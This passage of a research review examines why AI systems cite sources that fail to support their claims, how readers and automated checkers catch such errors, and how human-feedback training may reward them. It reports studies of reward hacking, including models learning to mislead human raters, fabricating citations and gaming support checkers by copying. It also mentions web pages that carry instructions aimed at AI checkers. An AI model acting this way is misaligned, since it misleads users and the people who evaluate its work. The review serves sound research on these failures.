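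*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reports that the letter had been cited 608 times by March 30, 2017, compared with a median of 11 citations for 11 other letters the journal published around the same time. Citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the opioid OxyContin reached the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*.

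Two reviewers independently judged how each of the 608 articles portrayed the letter. Of these, 439 (72.2%) used it to support the view that patients given opioids rarely become addicted, and 491 (80.8%) did not mention that Porter and Jick had studied patients in hospital. At least 322 articles must have done both (439 + 491 − 608). The six grades of support show how far different claims depart from the letter.

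| Claim that cites the letter | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction was rare in hospital patients with no history of it. | Accurate | This is what Porter and Jick concluded. |
| Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids. | Partially supported | The claim drops the hospital setting and the patients' history. |
| Patients who take opioids for years for chronic pain rarely become addicted. | Peripheral | The letter has no data on long-term treatment. |
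| Pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk". | Misreported | Porter and Jick found four cases. |

The last claim comes from a published paper that CBS News quoted. The second counts as only a minor error under the six grades, but Leung and colleagues found it in most of the articles.

Three of the four premises fit this case well. The letter passes any existence check, it is on the right topic, and no index carried a warning about it. Its citation count would have looked like an endorsement. BibAgent's method might well have confirmed the misreading, since most citing authors shared it.

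The premise about reading fits this case badly. The full text takes less than a minute to read. A doctor in the 1990s might have needed a library to find it, but the words "hospitalized medical patients" are in the first sentence. The misreading lasted because few people checked the text, not because the check was long or subtle. The invented references at NeurIPS escaped notice for the same reason, which weakens the idea that the two faults are missed for different reasons.

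People can misreport even the correction. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, a review of pain treatment, says 439 authors cited the letter as proof that addiction was rare in long-term opioid therapy. Leung and colleagues counted 439 articles that cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. Their conclusion mentions long-term therapy but gives no number for it. Checkers might disagree about whether the review's sentence is fully or only partially supported.

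### From difficulty to catch rates

A person catches a bad citation only if they run a check that could expose the fault and the check succeeds:

s = p × d

Here s is the catch rate, p is the chance that the person runs the check, and d is the chance that the check exposes the fault. The premises mostly concern d. They are relevant to p only because people tend to skip checks that take a lot of effort.

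Suppose a reader checks one in ten references to see whether it exists, and the check exposes 95% of the fabrications among them. The reader also reads one in twenty sources to see whether it supports the claim, and notices 60% of the unsupportive ones among those. Overall, the reader catches 9.5% of fabricated references and 3% of unsupportive sources. The reader is about three times as likely to catch a fabrication, as the argument predicts, but misses more than 90% of each kind.

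Journals may be in a similar position. The audit by Zhao and colleagues implies that journals removed about 15% of the fabricated references in bioRxiv preprints. Even if they caught no unsupportive sources, their catch rates for the two problems would differ by only about 15 percentage points.

Nobody knows how often peer review catches unsupportive sources. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that 39% of sampled biomedical citations were inaccurate. That is a large share to remain after review, but the catch rate also depends on the share before review. If 40% of the citations in the manuscripts were inaccurate, reviewers caught almost none of the inaccurate ones. If 78% were, they caught half.

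### Testing both faults on the same people

No published experiment appears to have given the same people both fabricated references and unsupportive sources and compared how often they noticed each. The closest test, by Patty Liu and her coauthors, used AI models as checkers instead of people. The researchers planted faults in excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, mostly before lawyers used AI to write. In a summary of the results, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they report that GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 100% of the nonexistent cases and 84.0% of the false descriptions of real cases.

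The result fits the argument, but the planted fabrications were unusually easy to catch. Each one cited a series of law reports that does not exist, whereas a model that invents a case usually names a real series. The agent also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted fault. Patty Liu and colleagues call false description the hardest fault to detect, but in their results the agent missed far more wrong page numbers. They say it missed these because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

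An experiment on people could borrow the planting method and improve on it in five ways:

- Use invented references that models have actually produced, including composites, and real sources at every grade of support.
- Keep each claim's wording the same and change only its citation. Each participant would see a claim once, with one version of the citation. Irons and colleagues, in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), took a similar precaution when they edited their planted errors to match the correct answers in format and detail.
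- Keep faults fairly rare. Patty Liu and colleagues planted them in half of their excerpts from briefs, and people who expect that many faults will look harder than usual.
- Include plenty of sound citations and ask participants why they rejected a source. Otherwise someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.
- Run two rounds. In the first, participants would decide whether to rely on an answer, with no mention of citations. In the second, they would check every citation.

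The first round would measure the catch rate in ordinary use (s), and the second would roughly measure how well the checks work when people run them (d). Participants should include both specialists and ordinary readers, and some sources should be behind a paywall.

The experiment would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two catch rates, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgments needed for each kind of fault is about:

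n = 7.84 × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

If people catch 10% of fabricated references and 5% of unsupportive sources, n is about 431. If each participant judges two of each kind, and the similarity between one person's judgments raises n by a fifth, the experiment would need about 260 people, slightly fewer than each of the two large trust experiments had.

If a difference appeared only in the second round, the argument would be right about the checks but would matter little to casual readers. If participants caught unrelated sources more often than invented papers, but partly supportive sources less often, the general claim that unsupportive sources are harder to catch would be wrong, and the answer would depend on the grade of support.

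### Harder to catch and more harmful

A fault can be hard to catch and do little damage. The total harm from one kind of bad citation is roughly:

harm = number of bad citations × (1 − s) × average damage from each one missed

The argument in four premises is only about s.

Several writers think that unsupportive sources also do more damage than fabricated references. Stanford HAI suggests that in legal research they "may be even more pernicious" than invented cases. Patty Liu and colleagues say that false descriptions of real cases are the error most likely to distort legal outcomes.

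Porter and Jick's letter is the most serious example. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched a public archive of documents from lawsuits against opioid companies and found 3,666 that cited the letter or one of 14 other real articles in support of five inaccurate claims. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, gave its sales staff a template letter to answer doctors' worries about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misdescribed how long their patients had taken the drugs. An invented article probably could not have been used this way for so long, because a doctor who asked for a copy would have found that it didn't exist.

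Leung and colleagues believe the pattern of citation contributed to the opioid crisis. But their study counted citations and did not measure prescriptions, so it can't show how much harm the letter did apart from the marketing around it.

On the other side, a fabricated reference gives the reader no evidence, while a partly supportive paper at least leads to some that is relevant. Ansari argues that citations provide evidence, let readers trace a finding and credit the people who made it, and that an invented source does none of these. Invented sources also waste the time of people who look for them. Judges quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* complain that fake cases take them away from more pressing work. Ansari reports that Deloitte Australia refunded 98,000 Australian dollars over a government report with fabricated citations.

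Stanford HAI's judgment also applies only to answers that describe the law correctly but cite a case that doesn't support the description. A lawyer who relies on such an answer still has the law right, which is usually better than getting both the law and the authority wrong.

Comparing the worst known cases is unfair to unsupportive sources, because Porter and Jick's letter could mislead people for 37 years with the help of an industry's marketing budgets, while invented references have been common for only a few years. A fairer comparison keeps the claim the same and varies how much the reader checks. Suppose an answer gives a dangerously high dose of a medicine. A reader who opens no sources is equally misled whether the citation is invented or unsupportive. A reader who checks only that the source exists is warned if the reference is invented but falsely reassured if it is real. A reader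 who tries to read the source is also warned if the reference is invented, but a real paper may give them the correct dose.

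## Exact quotations and automated checks

Since most readers check neither existence nor support, it matters how much of the work software can do for them.

### Dead and invented links

The simplest tool is urlhealth, 83 lines of Python code by Rao and colleagues. It requests the page at an address and sorts the address by the reply:

1. If the page opens, the address is live.
2. If the server replies "not found", urlhealth looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine. An address with a copy is stale, and one without is probably invented.
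3. If the server gives any other reply, or none, the address is unknown.

Rao and colleagues gave urlhealth to three models answering 435 questions with web search. The models could test their links and replace bad ones before finishing.

| Model | Dead links without urlhealth | Dead links with urlhealth | Reduction | Unknown with urlhealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 19.7% |
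| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6 times | 20.2% |

The tool clearly removes most dead links, but "under 1%" is probably too low. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 addresses of unknown status from earlier answers in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share also holds here, another 1% to 2% of each model's links are dead, more than the table counts. They also classed 1.8% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with 0.6% dead.

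The result also depends on the model acting on the warnings. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. 7.5% of its final links were not live, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A script that deleted flagged links would avoid this problem, but it would leave some claims without a citation.

The experiment measured only whether links worked. A model that swaps a dead link for any live page on the same topic may turn a fabricated reference into an unsupportive source.

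### Bibliographic references

Shi and colleagues turned their field-by-field rule for references to papers into a program, CiteAudit. It extracts each reference from a PDF, looks for it among references it has already verified, then searches the web and finally scholarly sites. It stops as soon as it finds a matching record.

The CiteAudit test used 3,356 references from real manuscripts and public indexes, 467 of which were faulty. CiteAudit caught 444 of the faulty references (95.1%) and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 genuine ones (5.2%). GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged 47% of the genuine references and GPT-5.2 flagged 48%, although GPT-5.2 had flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in a test set with artificial errors. Results on artificial errors can therefore be a poor guide to how a system performs on real manuscripts.

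About three quarters of the references CiteAudit flagged were faulty, but that share depends on how common faults are. They made up 14% of the test set. If g is the share of faulty references in an ordinary paper, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.951g / (0.951g + 0.052(1 − g))

If g is 1%, only 16% of the flags would be right. A paper with 40 genuine references would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.948^40), assuming the errors are independent. An editor could use CiteAudit to choose which references to look up, but not to reject papers automatically.

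Li, Lin and Ma tested their own program, CiteTracer, on 957 references from submissions that two conferences had rejected for fabricated references. It labeled 929 of them (97.1%) hallucinated and marked the other 28 for a person to review. But every reference in the test was fabricated, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. These references may also be easier to catch than the ones the conference chairs missed, because the chairs had already found all of them.

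The false alarms appear only in CiteTracer's test on artificial errors. CiteTracer labeled 3.3% of genuine references as hallucinated when it used the authors' bibliography files, and 6.8% when it extracted the references from PDFs, which are usually all that reviewers have.

A second model can clear some false alarms. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) had an AI judge reconsider the verdicts of a stricter checker. On 50 references, this raised agreement with hand-assigned labels from 46% to 96%, but a program that approved every reference would have scored 88%, because 88% of them were genuine. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the checker in a reference's favor. However, the combined system found only 78% of 73 hand-labeled fabrications, and only 78% of the references it flagged as fabricated actually were.

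### Exact quotations

Citations are also easier to check if an answer supports each claim with a word-for-word passage from the source. A program can then search the source for those words to determine whether the quotation is real. This check would have caught the fake quotation from *Deutsch* in An's motion. The reader also doesn't have to look for the relevant passage.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well 14 models can support their claims with exact quotations. They wrote 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes with the help of an AI model, gave the models relevant sections of four clinical guidelines, and asked for a quotation after each claim. A program searched for each quotation in the cited section, ignoring differences in capitals and formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. An AI judge then compared each claim with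 its quotations, without seeing the rest of the guideline.

| Model | Claims with a matching quotation | Claims at least partly supported by it | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Most of the larger models can copy text accurately, but their quotations often don't cover the whole claim. For about 61% of Claude Opus 5's claims, the quotation was real but supported only part of the claim, mostly because the model quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%.

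A true quotation can also mislead. Suppose Haddad's paper on evening walks contains this sentence: "Evening walks did not harm sleep, but we did not test walks just before bed." An answer could quote it in two misleading ways:

- "Evening walks did not harm sleep." The words are exact, and they fully support the claim "Evening walks do not harm sleep". The reader never learns what Haddad left untested.
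- "Evening walks did not harm sleep ... just before bed." Every word is Haddad's and the order is unchanged, but the ellipsis has created a finding that Haddad never reported.

A program that accepts ellipses could pass both. Requiring answers to quote whole sentences would prevent both, but it would not help if Haddad mentioned the time of the walks only in the methods section, several pages from the quoted result. To catch that, someone has to read more of the paper than the answer quotes.

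### Automated support checks

When an answer has no quotation, or too short a one, a program has to find the evidence itself. He and colleagues built a pipeline with three stages:

1. A language model isolates the part of the sentence that the citation covers and rewrites it as a statement about the source, much as their human annotators did.
2. The model selects up to ten sentences from the full paper that bear on the statement. A script matches each one to the original text, so that the next stage works from the paper's own words.
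3. A classifier labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error.

They scored the classifiers with macro F1. For one label, F1 combines precision p (the share of the classifier's uses of the label that are right) and recall r (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most citations are accurate, so a program that approved every citation would score well. Its macro F1 would be below one third, because its F1 would be zero for both kinds of error.

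The best score among 18 classifiers was 0.69 when the search used the rewritten sentence and 0.60 when it used the original. Rewriting helped mainly in the second stage, where it raised the share of relevant sentences found from 50% to 64%.

The best score was only 0.75 even when people had prepared the claims and evidence, so finding the evidence is not the only difficulty. Some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful labels, since the human annotators sometimes disagreed. The test was small, with 144 citations from one field.

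The pipeline costs about 1.2 cents per citation, or 34 cents for an answer with 28 citations. He and colleagues recommend using it for screening and having experts review what it flags.

BibAgent, by Li and colleagues, saves computation by stopping early. It picks the passages most relevant to the claim and gives them, three sentences at a time, to a small model that estimates whether they imply or contradict it. If the small model is more than 90% confident, BibAgent returns that model's verdict. Otherwise a larger model judges the passages several times, and BibAgent returns the majority verdict, or "undecidable" if the majority is below 60%.

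On sources with open full text, BibAgent scored between 80 and 100 out of 100, depending on the underlying model. The same models scored between 55 and 97 when given the whole paper. BibAgent also processed 45% to 79% less text.

These scores are generous because each case allowed three tries, and only one had to give a correct verdict with a correct explanation. Every case was a miscitation, so the test doesn't show how often BibAgent rejects sound citations. Stopping early has the same weakness as a short quotation. If the small model finds a passage saying that evening walks did not harm sleep, BibAgent may approve the claim without checking when the walks took place.

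### Paywalled sources

When BibAgent can't open a source, it relies on what later papers say about it. It scored between 54 and 80 with this method, compared with 2 to 36 for the same models using web search. The test left out miscitations that depend on a paper's limitations and overall argument, on the grounds that nobody could detect them without the text.

Allowing three tries matters more here. GPT-5 had the highest score, 80.3. If the three tries were independent, a single try would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.803)^(1/3), or about 42%. The tries probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the rate for one try is between 42% and 80%.

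Li and colleagues designed BibAgent to withhold a verdict when it has fewer than six citing papers. Porter and Jick's often misreported letter would easily have met that minimum.

### How closely models match human readers

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 624 pairs of claims and citations from a report with planted errors. In one pair, the claim was that a Taylor series is a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook described it as an infinite one. The models' F1 scores for recognizing supported claims ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error, so an expensive model was not clearly better than a cheap one. However, some models accepted more bad citations, while others rejected more good ones.

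Six models helped produce the correct labels, and a person settled the 115 cases where they disagreed about whether a source supported a claim. Each model agreed with the person in only 43% to 67% of those cases. These were the hardest cases, but they are also the ones where a reader most needs help. The test used models released by mid-2026, so newer ones may do better.

The results are better when a model only has to pick out suspicious claims. In *GANDR* (2026), Qian, Wang and colleagues had one copy of a model write legal answers and another check each claim against the passage it cited, without seeing the first copy's reasoning. Measured against the judgments of two law-trained annotators on 148 claims, the audit caught 88% of the claims that lacked full support, and 80% of its flags were right. It was worse at identifying what was wrong with a claim, agreeing only weakly with the annotators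 on which of four verdicts the claim deserved.

If the same rates applied to the answer with 28 citations, 7 of them unsupportive, the audit would flag about eight citations. Six of those flags would be correct, and the audit would miss one unsupportive citation. At ten minutes per citation, the reader would spend 80 minutes checking the flagged ones instead of 4 hours 40 minutes checking all 28.

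The audit worked much less well for correcting answers. When Qian and colleagues made the system rewrite any answer whose audit score was too low, the share of answers that reached the right conclusion and cited only passages the system had retrieved fell from 70.8% to 48.1%.

### What remains for a person

Some claims can't be verified by checking one passage at a time. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an answer said that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property and cited a clause about revenue sharing. The audit rightly flagged the claim as unsupported, but no single clause could have supported it, because confirming that a topic is missing requires reading the whole contract.

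Closed sources also need to be checked by a person, ideally one with a library subscription. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its citation checker not to treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction. It also requires separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, so that a good source found elsewhere can't excuse a bad citation. It tells the checker to ignore any commands inside the sources, since a web page could contain text telling an AI checker to approve it.

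People also have to test the checkers, because a model that judges well in one setting may not in another. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, four AI judges each agreed with a human author on at least 70% of 100 items. Only one, a Gemini model, reached 0.7 on kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

The hardest errors to find are those that the writing model and the checking model share. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked models and people to judge from abstracts whether papers had largely resolved a research question. Two frontier models from different companies gave the same label to 67 of 90 items, with a kappa of 0.60. This kappa was three times the one between the two human labelers, a non-expert and a professional team. The models' kappa with the professional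 team was 0.17 to 0.26. The task was not citation checking, and the people agreed too little to establish whether the models were wrong. Still, a second model's approval is probably weaker confirmation than a second person's.

An audit can be useful even when the same model does the writing and the checking. Qian and colleagues used one model for both when they measured the 88% catch rate, and they did not test whether a different model would have caught more. Opening a few of the approved citations is still worthwhile, because any misreading repeated in the check will be among them.

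## What human ratings teach a model about citations

Because developers train models on human ratings, the bad citations that raters miss can affect how later models cite sources.

### How ratings become a training signal

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

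P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. Developers then adjust the language model in many small steps so that it writes answers with higher scores.

A reward model can reflect only what raters noticed. If they never opened the sources, their choices won't show that Okafor's trial supports the claim about sleep and Petrov's doesn't.

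### What unequal catch rates do

Suppose a citation earns 1 point for making an answer look well sourced, and loses 5 points if a rater notices that it is bad. If the probability of a rater noticing is s, the citation's expected score is 1 − 5s.

| Citation | Catch rate | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | 60% | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Unsupportive source | 10% | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| No citation | – | 0 |
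| Sound citation | 0% | +1 |

Training on these scores discourages the model from inventing references but rewards it for citing sources that don't support its claims. If the model can't find a paper that backs its claim, it scores higher by citing Petrov than by citing nothing. This advantage disappears when raters catch 20% of unsupportive citations, where 1 − 5s = 0. In general, the threshold catch rate is the gain from looking well sourced divided by the penalty for being caught.

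A sound citation still scores highest, so training also favors better sources when the model can find them. But the incentive is weak, because replacing an unsupportive source with a sound one gains 0.5 points, compared with 3 points for replacing a fabricated reference.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- Raters check often enough to catch most fabricated references. The casual reader in the earlier example caught 9.5% of fabricated references and 3% of unsupportive sources. With those rates, both faults earn a reward (+0.53 and +0.85), and training encourages invention too.
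- Raters never reject a sound citation. If they wrongly rejected 10% of sound citations, these would also score +0.5, and the reward would not distinguish them from unsupportive ones.
- Raters can express how bad a fault is. In a plain comparison they can only pick a winner. If they pick the answer with the extra citation whenever they see no fault, and the other answer whenever they catch one, the bad citation wins more often than it loses until the catch rate reaches 50%.
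- The catch rate stays the same during training. Suppose raters catch 18% of the unsupportive sources with a suspicious title and 2% of the rest. The first kind scores +0.1 and the second +0.9, so the model will shift towards the second, and the overall catch rate will fall although the raters are as careful as before.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

OpenAI was one of the first developers to train a model on human ratings of sourced answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to search the web through a text browser. When the model quoted a passage, the browser recorded it as a reference only if the words were on the page. The model therefore couldn't cite a page that didn't exist, and the main remaining risk was that its sources wouldn't support its claims.

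People first demonstrated the task about 6,000 times, and raters then made about 21,500 comparisons between answers. The reward model was trained on about 16,000 of them. The instructions emphasized trustworthy references that support the answer, but training used only the raters' overall preferences. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward score. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

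Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, so they did not directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that gives a word-for-word quotation with each answer. Raters marked whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show that all of it was true. This should help raters catch more unsupported answers, because every rater has to check for support and the evidence is short. DeepMind kept only raters who agreed with its researchers' preferences at least 85% of the time, and trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs.

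| Method | Short factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples only | 50% | 36% |
| With reinforcement learning added | 61% | 46% |
| Best answer chosen by the reward model | 80% | 67% |

The table shows the share of answers that raters judged both plausible and supported. Each column covers only about 120 questions, so the gain from reinforcement learning alone may be partly chance. The gain from choosing among many answers (64 for the short questions and 16 for the others) is much larger.

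However, the reward model received only the quotation, not the rest of the source. A quotation from Haddad's paper that omitted the three hours between the walk and bedtime would still have scored well. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their model could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The model also showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test based on common misconceptions.

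### Training that makes errors harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training a model on human approval changes how often people catch its mistakes. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

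| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of arguments about the passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On the questions, readers went from rejecting most wrong answers to accepting most of them.

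The models also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly. In one case the trained model made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and the reader gave them as a reason for agreeing. The trained models also picked out real text from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. This is close to citing an unsupportive source, since the text is real and a reader has to understand its context to see the problem.

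When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, not reinforcement learning itself. But the models were small and are now old, and the test did not involve citations to outside sources.

### Which citations people vote for

On Search Arena, a public website, users ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed search-augmented models and vote for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed about 12,000 votes and found that answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, they also had an AI pipeline label whether each citation supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones (0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant link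 with winning.

A reward model trained on these votes would probably score an irrelevant source almost as highly as a sound one. The link between the number of citations and votes is only a correlation, though, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who could open the sources, and controlled for the answers' length and content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. The votes came from a platform whose users, according to its makers' paper *SciArena* (2025), clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations.

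In a second set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that experts penalized answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. Raters can see this mismatch without opening a source, so the result doesn't show how often they notice that a source fails to support a claim.

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges to save money. The four judges that Hou and colleagues tested had no access to the sources, so they could not check whether the sources supported the answers. All four favored varied citations more strongly than the human researchers did.

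### Training and fabricated references

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found that fabricated citations became more common with training in open models answering without search. If raters caught 60% of fabricated references, training should have made them rarer. The paper followed three model families from the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished version. On questions about rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% to 56.7%.

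Most of that rise came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates example answers, so human preferences can't explain it. The preference training that followed added a smaller increase. Part of the change also arises because only 5% to 21% of the raw models' answers contained a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished models.

The study also built a crude preference model that judged answers only by surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the cited authors' names looked plausible. This model preferred the finished model's answer to the raw model's in 86% of pairs. The preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the preference model was rewarding quantity. The study did not change the reward during training, and it acknowledges that plain instruction-following could produce the same pattern. It also recorded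 no unsupportive sources, probably because its checker missed them, so the results can't show whether training encourages that fault.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a small model for citations, legal jargon and length, with no penalty for errors, as if no error were ever caught. Citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the model reached its length limit before giving an answer. Every case name they extracted passed a format check, which can't show whether the cases exist.

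### Training on automated support checks

Software can check far more citations than raters can. If it caught 88% of unsupportive sources, the share caught in Qian and colleagues' audit of legal answers, the expected score in the example would fall from +0.5 to −3.4.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that scores research agents on their citations. A program finds the claims in an answer and checks whether each citation points to a document the agent retrieved. An AI judge gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and decides separately whether the source is relevant. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a similar reward that gives a weight of 0.6 to an F1 score for content and 0.4 to format.

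If the two systems define these parts in the same way, an answer with one claim that needs a citation would score as follows.

| Citation | Content | Format | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Partial support | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Real and relevant, no support | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fabricated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So even with a perfect judge, a real source that doesn't support the claim earns more than no citation. The judge is also lenient, because *DEEPRUBRIC* instructs it to count a statement as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. Haddad's paper could get full marks for the claim that evening walks do not harm sleep, "even just before bed".

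Some designers anticipate that models may exploit the reward. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system for writing peer reviews and replies to them, deducts points when an answer has more than 3.5 citations per source. *FineRef* (2026) rewards a model for both identifying and correcting errors in its own citations.

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested whether models learn to exploit a support check. They trained a model to increase the share of its sentences that an automated checker found supported by the passages it had been given. The model learned to copy from the passages, because copied sentences almost always pass. The researchers then tried two common defenses, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying.

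| Training | Sentences the checker accepted | Text copied | Average length | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% |
| Support reward, drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% |
| Support reward, copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% |

Every version had a better support score than the original model but gave the correct short answer less often. With the copying penalty, two thirds of the sentences were also empty, meaning the checker accepted them based on the question alone. An example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

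Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to sentences that the model had written itself, that added something to the question and that the passages supported. They also scored each sentence separately, so that a good answer could not raise the score of a bad sentence in it. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, according to a judge not used in training. Human annotators confirmed the drop. The answers also contained more supported sentences than before.

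Two AI judges compared whole answers and rated the improved ones only about as good as the original model's. If human raters behave the same way, training on overall preferences would do little to improve how well a model's answers are supported. The test also checked sentences against all the supplied passages, not against a particular citation, so a model could still cite the wrong source for a supported sentence.

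### Which links have been measured

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| General users favor answers with more citations | Measured as a correlation, but researchers with access to the sources favored fewer |
| Raters catch fabricated references more often than unsupportive sources | Inferred from the difficulty of the checks |
| Reward models reproduce raters' choices | Measured for overall preference, not for bad citations |
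| Training on approval makes errors harder to catch | Measured for wrong answers and programs in small models |
| Training makes fabricated references more common | Measured in open models without search, but the cause is uncertain |
| Training on ratings makes unsupportive sources more common | Inferred |
| Training on support checks reduces unsupported sentences | Measured, but simple versions also led to copying, empty sentences or refusals |

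Researchers could test the inferred links by training two copies of one model on ratings of the same answers. The first copy's raters would be shown only the answers and their reference lists, while the second copy's raters would have to open every source. They would then count the fabricated references and unsupportive sources in each copy's new answers. If the example is right, the first copy would cite more unsupportive sources than the second, and it might also invent more references if its raters rarely looked them up.
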